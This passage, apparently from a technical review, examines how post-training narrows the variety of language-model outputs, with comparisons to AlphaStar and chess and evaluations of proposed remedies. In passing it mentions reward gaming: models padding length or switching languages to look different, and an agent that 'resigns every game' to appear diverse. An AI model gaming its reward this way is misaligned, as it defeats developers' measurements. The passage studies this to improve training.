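With 30 days on each side, the fall after analysis updates was 0.27. The direction is consistent, but the 15-day result only just reached statistical significance. The researchers classed an update as analysis-related if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which covers both major improvements and minor repairs. They acknowledge that some of the lost variety may have been bad openings that players were right to give up.

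The same data seem less encouraging about learning than the Go studies. Players who had analysed more of their lost games performed better, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation, so motivated players would apparently have improved anyway. Stronger players sought feedback on their losses more often, and feedback was more closely linked to improvement for them, so the gap between strong and weak players tended to widen. Go professionals work full-time with far better programs than they had before 2017, which may be why their gains look more convincing.

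### Drawing the opening position by lot

Chess960 prevents players from relying on memorised openings by arranging the pieces behind the pawns in a random order, which is the same for both sides. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, introduced it in 1996, and organisers of elite tournaments have recently promoted it as Freestyle Chess. The bishops must stand on squares of different colours, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 placements. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and there are 10 ways to place the knights on the five squares left. The king must stand between the rooks, so the last three pieces have only one arrangement, and the total is 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions.

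Chess960 draws the starting position at random from 960 possibilities, which adds 9.9 bits of entropy before anyone moves if each position is equally likely. A player with 960 hours to prepare can spend all of them on ordinary chess, but only one on each Chess960 position. Programs remain just as strong, but their recommendations are much harder to memorize.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* tested a different kind of rule change. Removing castling, which moves the king to safety beside a rook, eliminates the Berlin Defence. Limiting pawns to one square at a time leaves more playable openings, while some faster versions of the game leave fewer. A rule change can therefore remove a dominant line or create one.

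Chess960 randomizes the starting position, much as AlphaStar's training drew a different human build order for each game. Players may still approach all 960 positions in a similar way, and the rules don't reward them for developing their own style.

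## Loss of output variety in language models after post-training

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in a similar order to AlphaGo and AlphaStar. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human text. The resulting base model can continue any kind of text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses them to build a reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as a correct answer to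 a math problem.

To measure variety, researchers ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. "Time is a river" and "the years flow past like water" express nearly the same idea in different words, so the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | How it works | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its meaning, and the score is the average distance between answers | 0 if all answers mean the same, near 1 if they are unrelated |
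| Effective number of distinct outputs (Vendi score) | Uses the same embeddings to count answers, with similar ones counting as less than two | 1 if 16 answers are identical, 16 if they are unrelated |
| Distinct n-grams | Counts different sequences of one to five words or word pieces, corrected for length | High if the wording varies |
| Logical contradiction | A classifier judges whether one answer follows from another or contradicts it | Near 0 if the answers imply each other, above 1 if they tend to conflict |

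The Vendi score resembles the effective number of openings in Go, except that it allows for partial similarity. Two answers with an embedding similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 answers.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers released the training data and a copy of the network after each stage. They compared 13 copies, each with about 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The developers made the other six, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

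Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions that people answer differently depending on their values. The researchers removed the written reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table shows how much embedding distance each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
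|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | | | −7% | 93% |

After post-training, the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on average, and from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories. The wording became more varied at the same time. On stories, the Think line's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so post-training would have appeared to increase variety if measured by n-grams alone. A model that tells much the same story in many different words resembles a StarCraft agent that always follows one plan but varies its individual orders.

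Logical contradiction between answers fell less. On questions about values, the final Think model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether the Think model expresses several viewpoints or is inconsistent.

They attribute the early loss in the Think line to its supervised fine-tuning data, roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's examples came from a broader mix of sources. The explanation is plausible, but the two lines differ in more than the number of sources. The developers started the Instruct line's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model that had already lost 62%, so the Instruct line's 38% is the net loss after two rounds of fine-tuning. The two sets of examples also differ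 in other ways, such as whether they contain reasoning. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model on sets that differ only in how many models wrote them.

AlphaStar got its variety from imitating many human players, and training to win risked reducing it. Language models get theirs from pretraining on human text. Supervised fine-tuning is a second round of imitation, and in the Think line it copied only two teachers. The equivalent for AlphaStar would have been training on human replays and then on millions of games played by two programs. Most of the variety was gone before the model received any reward, so preference optimization had little left to remove. Sha and colleagues' tic-tac-toe model narrowed in the same way when it was trained on examples with a single best move per position.

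The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had learned little, and a policy that has barely changed will keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt and the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, while the final Think model scored 93%. The main exception was a version trained longer on code, which raised its first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its programs were about as varied overall as the base model's, with an embedding distance of 0.44 compared with 0.41, but its correct programs were very similar to each other, with a distance of 0.07.

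The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, preference optimization increased the Instruct line's diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Like a game agent that learns to avoid bad moves, a language model should lose some variety as it stops making mistakes. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones. The last column of the table divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers:

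| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct | Final Instruct, all answers | Final Instruct, correct | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
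| IFEval (instructions with checkable conditions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |

On HumanEval, most of the lost variety consisted of wrong programs, while on IFEval almost all of it was among acceptable answers. Karouzos and colleagues report similar shares for mathematics and HumanEval and a somewhat lower share, 83%, for IFEval. They report only 38% for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in their own tables.

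Losing correct answers matters when a user samples a model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve, so comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

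Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the reasoning to test whether reasoning before answering narrows the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points and the answers stayed as similar as before. They conclude that the loss of variety lies in the network's weights and that changing the format at the time of use does not recover it. But the results varied by task. On the three summarization tasks, the embedding distance roughly doubled without the reasoning, although another language model, acting as judge, rated the summaries much lower.

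Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers could not separate good variety from bad. The judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. Some of the base model's variety was probably incoherent writing, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Studies that blamed RLHF

Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave less varied answers than models with only supervised fine-tuning, according to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk's team found this loss in summarization, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

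The Olmo results fit this pattern. In the Instruct line, preference optimization removed 53% and 44% of the base model's diversity on two news summarization tasks, but only 15% and 5% on the two instruction-following tasks. A comparison that starts from the supervised model misses any diversity already lost during supervised fine-tuning, so Kirk's result and the large early loss in the Think line can both be right. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work in which diversity in story writing fell most at DPO, and other work that attributes the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning.

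Two 2025 papers argued more broadly that post-training reduces variety. Peter West and Christopher Potts reported that base models produce more diverse outputs than post-trained ones, and *NoveltyBench* introduced a test of whether models' answers are as diverse as people's.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several models instead of one may restore only limited variety, even though a league of game agents contains more strategies than any single agent. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, both described a phone case as "sleek, without compromising".

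These similarities are hard to interpret because answers to the same question share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to randomly chosen different questions, but say that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity.

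Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the answers of 25 models form two main groups, which compare time to a river or a weaver. Of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with many rarer comparisons among the rest. Among the answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Among the answers that Jiang's team supplied from 43 models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving.

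Schaeffer and colleagues' correction therefore describes answers even more concentrated on a single idea, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. They also point out that nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Many people would probably choose a river too. Both papers study finished models, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training and how much from similar pretraining data.

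### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues did compare models with people. Their collision ratio is the probability that two independent answers from a model to the same question match, divided by the same probability for two people. If people's choices among three answers split 40/35/25, like the moves in the earlier chess example, two randomly chosen people agree 34.5% of the time. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches its own answers 100% of the time, so its collision ratio is 100/34.5, or about 2.9. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers match as often as people's do, and a ratio below 1 means that they vary more.

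The researchers tested four post-trained models, two Gemma and two Qwen. Each answered questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closer to 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller training sets could do harm, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

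The researchers also compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions to 2,647 programming problems. The programs from both Gemma models were less varied than the human solutions, while those from both Qwen models were more varied. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human variety. The larger Qwen model was too varied on code even though it was too narrow on surveys. Some of the extra variety may come from mistakes, because the human programs had all passed the problems' tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models' ratios closer to 1.

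These results support the idea that the examples caused the loss of variety in the Think line. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from many people restored human levels of variety, even in models that had become too repetitive. But a model with a collision ratio of 1 is not necessarily humanlike. A model that gives the three answers in the example 25%, 40% and 35% of the time would have a ratio of exactly 1 but still choose the wrong answer most often.

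### Losing the ability to take another side

A language model may favour one view because it has lost the others or because nobody has asked for them. Similarly, AlphaStar's ladder games did not show whether it had lost other strategies or had not been asked to use them.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates two kinds of loss in language models. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, either neutrally or with a prompt telling the model to answer according to a stated value. Default collapse is a drift towards one side on neutral questions, and steerability loss is a growing inability to follow the instructions in the prompt.

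Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. The loss extended to areas of life that the training questions had not covered. It also appeared with DPO and RLHF, and grew when the researchers weakened the KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. The loss appeared later when the models answered in their own words. Some could still argue for the other side after they had stopped picking its option from a list.

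To test whether the models might have understood the instructions but refused to follow them, Dierking and colleagues also asked them which of the two actions matched a stated value. The models' ability to answer declined at nearly the same rate as their ability to follow instructions, and both were close to zero for Llama-3.1 by the end of training. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 only on matching questions with correct answers. After a few updates, both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, while the model mostly kept its trained preference on neutral questions. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so part of this recovery may come from practice with a closely related task.

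The language models in this experiment had no equivalent of AlphaStar's reward for following human build orders. Their training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers usually combine many goals in post-training. The experiment therefore shows that models can lose steerability, but not how much released models have lost.

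## Why post-training narrows language models and which remedies resemble those in games

RLHF uses the same kind of KL penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play, usually with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. As with the StarCraft plans, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty weight. When β is small, even slight differences in reward greatly change the answers' relative probabilities.

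### From majority to near certainty

If a share *p* of human raters prefers answer A to answer B, a standard reward model learns rewards that differ by ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the reference gives both answers the same probability. The best policy then has the odds

π(A) / π(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the case in which 80% of raters prefer A. The raters' odds are four to one. With β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰, about a million to one. DPO has the same optimum. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best policy gives answer A:

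| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

The model's answers match the raters' proportions only when β = 1. At the low end of the usual range for β, even a 51 to 49 preference makes the model give the favored answer almost every time, though so small a margin could easily be an accident of who did the rating.

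Whether this is harmful depends on why the raters disagree. If the 20% misread the question, dropping their answer removes an error, much as a majority vote would. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, probably often at random. But if the 20% hold a different view on, for example, how to reduce income inequality, the model gives their answer in only about one in a million responses.

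### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a language model would lose variety even with unlimited computing power and perfect training, because the best policy for the objective is narrow. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. An entropy bonus with the same weight has the same effect.

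The second reason is that the optimum keeps answers with equal rewards in the reference's proportions, whatever the value of β. In mathematics, for example, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0, so if the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the trained model will too.

Calling this second case collapse is a stretch, because the penalty here preserves whatever variety the reference has. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. By that standard, an agent that played a rare but sound human opening only as often as people do would count as collapsed.

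In one of their experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. At several values of β, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, although the formula predicts no change in the ratio between the two answers. A more likely cause is luck in sampling, which can also make a game agent lose one of two equally good openings.

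Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Because the exponential is always positive, any answer with a non-zero probability under the reference keeps a non-zero probability under the best policy. They conclude that a model trained with the penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

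Both claims are correct about the formula, because an answer can keep a non-zero probability and still almost never appear. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user who asked 10,000 times would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing it. The raters' choices have an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with about 0.00002 bits for the model's answers. The guarantee of non-zero probability also adds little, since a language model gives every possible text some probability even without a penalty. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring actions as the penalty weight approaches zero.

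Removing the penalty for straying from the reference model would make the concentration worse, although Slocum and colleagues blame that penalty for the loss of variety. Differences in reward cause the concentration, and a small penalty weight β does little to resist it. Sinha and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as a force that opposes collapse and needs careful tuning. Their inverse probability scaling gives larger rewards for rare successes, so the penalty only has to keep the model near its reference.

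Models can also lose variety before training uses any reward, which these explanations don't cover. In the Olmo 3 Think line, most of the variety disappeared during supervised fine-tuning. A penalty that then keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version keeps it close to a model that is already narrow.

### The penalty in practice

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so training programs estimate it from the answers the model writes. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators, K1 and K3. A program can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

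| Estimator | Where the program puts it | Does the average update match the intended penalty? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No, it is zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. For a one-word answer, this gives the same average update as a KL penalty in the opposite direction. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, that penalty would leave the minority answer with about 3.5% of the probability, far more than one in a million but far less than 20%.

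The optimum is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to the percentages in any particular model. Shah and colleagues judged the versions by accuracy and stability, mainly on mathematics, so their experiments don't show which version preserves the most variety.

### Remedies and their counterparts in games

Several proposed remedies have close relatives in game training, although most of their developers did not borrow them from there:

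| Remedy for language models | Closest counterpart in games |
|---|---|
| The model writes short annotations before its answer | AlphaStar's statistic z |
| Separate weights for entropy and for closeness to the reference | An entropy bonus added to a KL penalty |
| Rewards for answers that differ from the others | Diversity bonuses in populations of agents |
| Equal rewards for all good answers | Searches that keep the best solution of each kind |
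| Numbered roles in one model | z, and the ten chess players that share one network |

### Annotations that set the plan

AlphaStar's training drew a human build order for each game, so the agent's win rate did not decide which plan it practised. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for text. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, characters and so on. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the user's prompt, then tags that describe the example answer, then the answer itself. Training updates the model only on the answer, so the model should keep choosing tags as it did after pretraining. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

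The researchers trained models of three sizes and asked each for stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled every story for eight features, such as its genre and location, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
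| With annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| With annotations in training, but none before the answer | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Annotations closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model at the largest model size, 56% at the middle size, and 73% at the smallest. Without tags before the answer, the models were about as repetitive as those with ordinary fine-tuning. The same may have happened to AlphaStar when it played on the ladder without a z.

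Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned models on stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. The ordinary model wrote more varied stories when its examples were more varied, while the variety of the annotated model's stories depended much less on the examples. This fits the explanation that narrow examples caused the early loss of variety in the Olmo models.

The method had little effect on accuracy. Across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the annotated models averaged between 1.4 points better and 1.1 points worse than the ordinary ones. But the method takes a lot of effort, because it barely worked when the researchers added annotations only after pretraining. A developer has to annotate the pretraining text with another language model and train from the beginning. The experiments also ended with supervised fine-tuning. A later stage of reinforcement learning could push the model towards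 whichever tags earn the most reward, unless that stage also left the tags out of the update.

### Separate weights for variety and closeness

A KL penalty rewards entropy and closeness to the reference with the same weight. Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method called soft preference learning. Its best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

where α is the weight on entropy and β the weight on closeness. If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. Adding an entropy bonus of weight *c* to a KL penalty of weight β, as AlphaStar's training did, gives the same formula with α = β + c. Game developers, though, use much smaller bonuses.

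With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the 80/20 example gives the minority answer about 0.1% of the probability. With α = 1, it gets its full 20%, but the reference has little influence. At that setting, if the reference makes a garbled sentence a billion times less probable than a fluent one, the trained model makes it only about eight times less probable, unless the reward model also gives it a lower reward. The formula helps explain why Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when they raised α too far, and that the method worked best at intermediate values of α.

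The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature as the model picks each word. In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, a model trained with DPO kept using the same name and family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made its stories more varied but introduced strings of nonsense. Soft preference learning with α twice as large as β also increased variety, with much less damage. It flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so the best answer remains the most probable.

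Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful by giving models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. On the hardest school problems, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems DPO did better, and the more varied models were less accurate on a single attempt. The hardest group contains only those problems, from a sample of 200, that another model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, so the 10% gain may come from few problems.

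### Rewarding answers for being different

Population methods for games give a new agent a bonus for differing from existing ones. For language models, the population is a group of answers to the same prompt. DivPO changes the pairs used in preference optimization so that the preferred answer is rare and good and the rejected answer is common and poor. DARLING uses reinforcement learning and multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how much that answer differs from the others.

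GX-Chen and colleagues leave the comparison between answers out and change the reward itself. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every good answer then receives

R(anchor) + β · ln(π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(answer))

A good answer that is 15 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of about 2.7β, which makes the two equally probable at the optimum. Differences in reward above the threshold no longer matter. If the three StarCraft plans all counted as good, the agent would use each a third of the time and win 50% of its games, one percentage point less than with the human mixture.

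With MARA, many of the runs that had to write 1 or 2 produced both about equally often. In open-ended chat, a small model trained with MARA scored 1.45 to 1.60 on a reward model not used in its training, compared with 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA. It also gave slightly more distinct answers, but their embedding diversity was still below the starting model's. On a drug-design task, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules at the looser of two thresholds, but no more structurally different groups of them. MARA therefore caused almost no measured loss of quality, but it also added almost no broad variety outside the simplest task.

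### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a diversity reward with an input like z. Its method, MoDA, trains one model to answer in six roles by putting a line such as "You are role 3" before the prompt. Each answer receives a quality reward. If it passes a quality threshold, based on what the untrained model could do with that prompt, it also receives a bonus for its distance from the most similar answer by another role. Penalties discourage long answers and switching to another language, which are easy ways to look different.

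A role number in MoDA gets its meaning only from training, whereas AlphaStar's z describes something a person did. In this respect MoDA is closer to the chess team that shares a network. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer. Of 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", 40 were distinct, compared with 18 before training.

The paper compares MoDA with DivPO and DARLING, all trained from the same eight-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, and variety is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts:

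| Method | Variety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.13 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, with its original training data | 0.19 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, with MoDA's data | 0.20 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 73.2% |

The rival methods might do better if their own developers ran them. A larger problem is that the accuracy column covers single answers given without a role, while the variety column covers answers given with roles, so the table doesn't show how good the varied answers were. On tasks where the paper did score them, quality rose on a test of creative answers but fell from 4.03 to 3.80 for scientific hypotheses and from 4.25 to 3.96 for research proposals, where variety hardly increased.

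A version that reasons before answering reached a distance of 0.91 on the open-ended prompts. Jiang's team found distances of 0.8 to 0.9 between answers to randomly chosen, unrelated questions. Jiang's team may have used a different embedding network, but a distance as high as 0.91 suggests some answers had little to do with the prompt. The reasoning version's quality on the creative test fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and its accuracy on school mathematics from 90% to 84%.

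In one published example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night", and one of those four is a recent thriller that few such lists are likely to include.

The threshold matters. When only differences were rewarded, the answers were the most varied, but accuracy in the numbered roles collapsed. The resulting model resembles the agent that adds diversity to a population by resigning every game. A game's score reveals such an agent immediately, but a language model's developer has to rely on a reward model to detect the equivalent failure.

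### No league and no rival

None of these remedies resembles AlphaStar's league, in which exploiters train to beat the main agents. The setup of Juneja and colleagues comes closest. One model alters a correct step in a mathematical solution and earns +1 if the altered step is wrong but a second model accepts it. The second model learns to catch such errors, and half of its training examples come from current and past versions of the first, much as AlphaStar's main agents played frozen opponents. With the resulting checker, language models solved an average of 3.4 percentage points more problems than with the best earlier checker. But the setup is meant to produce a better checker, and the model that writes the errors is never used as an assistant.

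That contest also discourages repetition, unlike ordinary post-training. If the first model makes the same mistake every time, the second learns to spot it and the reward disappears. A StarCraft agent with only one opening has the same problem against opponents who study it. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the thousandth story about the same doctor earns as much as the first, even if users have grown tired of her.

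Making two copies of a language model compete for the raters' preference would not necessarily prevent narrowing. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, a model that always answers A wins most of its comparisons against any other policy, and its opponent gains nothing from knowing this in advance. The best policy has to mix answers only if preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Slocum and colleagues mention several methods for such preferences but note that these methods need complicated multi-agent training.

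Repeated attempts at a hard problem are an exception, because a second attempt that copies a failed first one is useless. In this case, a developer can measure how much variety helps, as in the tests with 128 attempts. For stories, advice and opinions, the developer has to decide how much to value variety and build that into the training.
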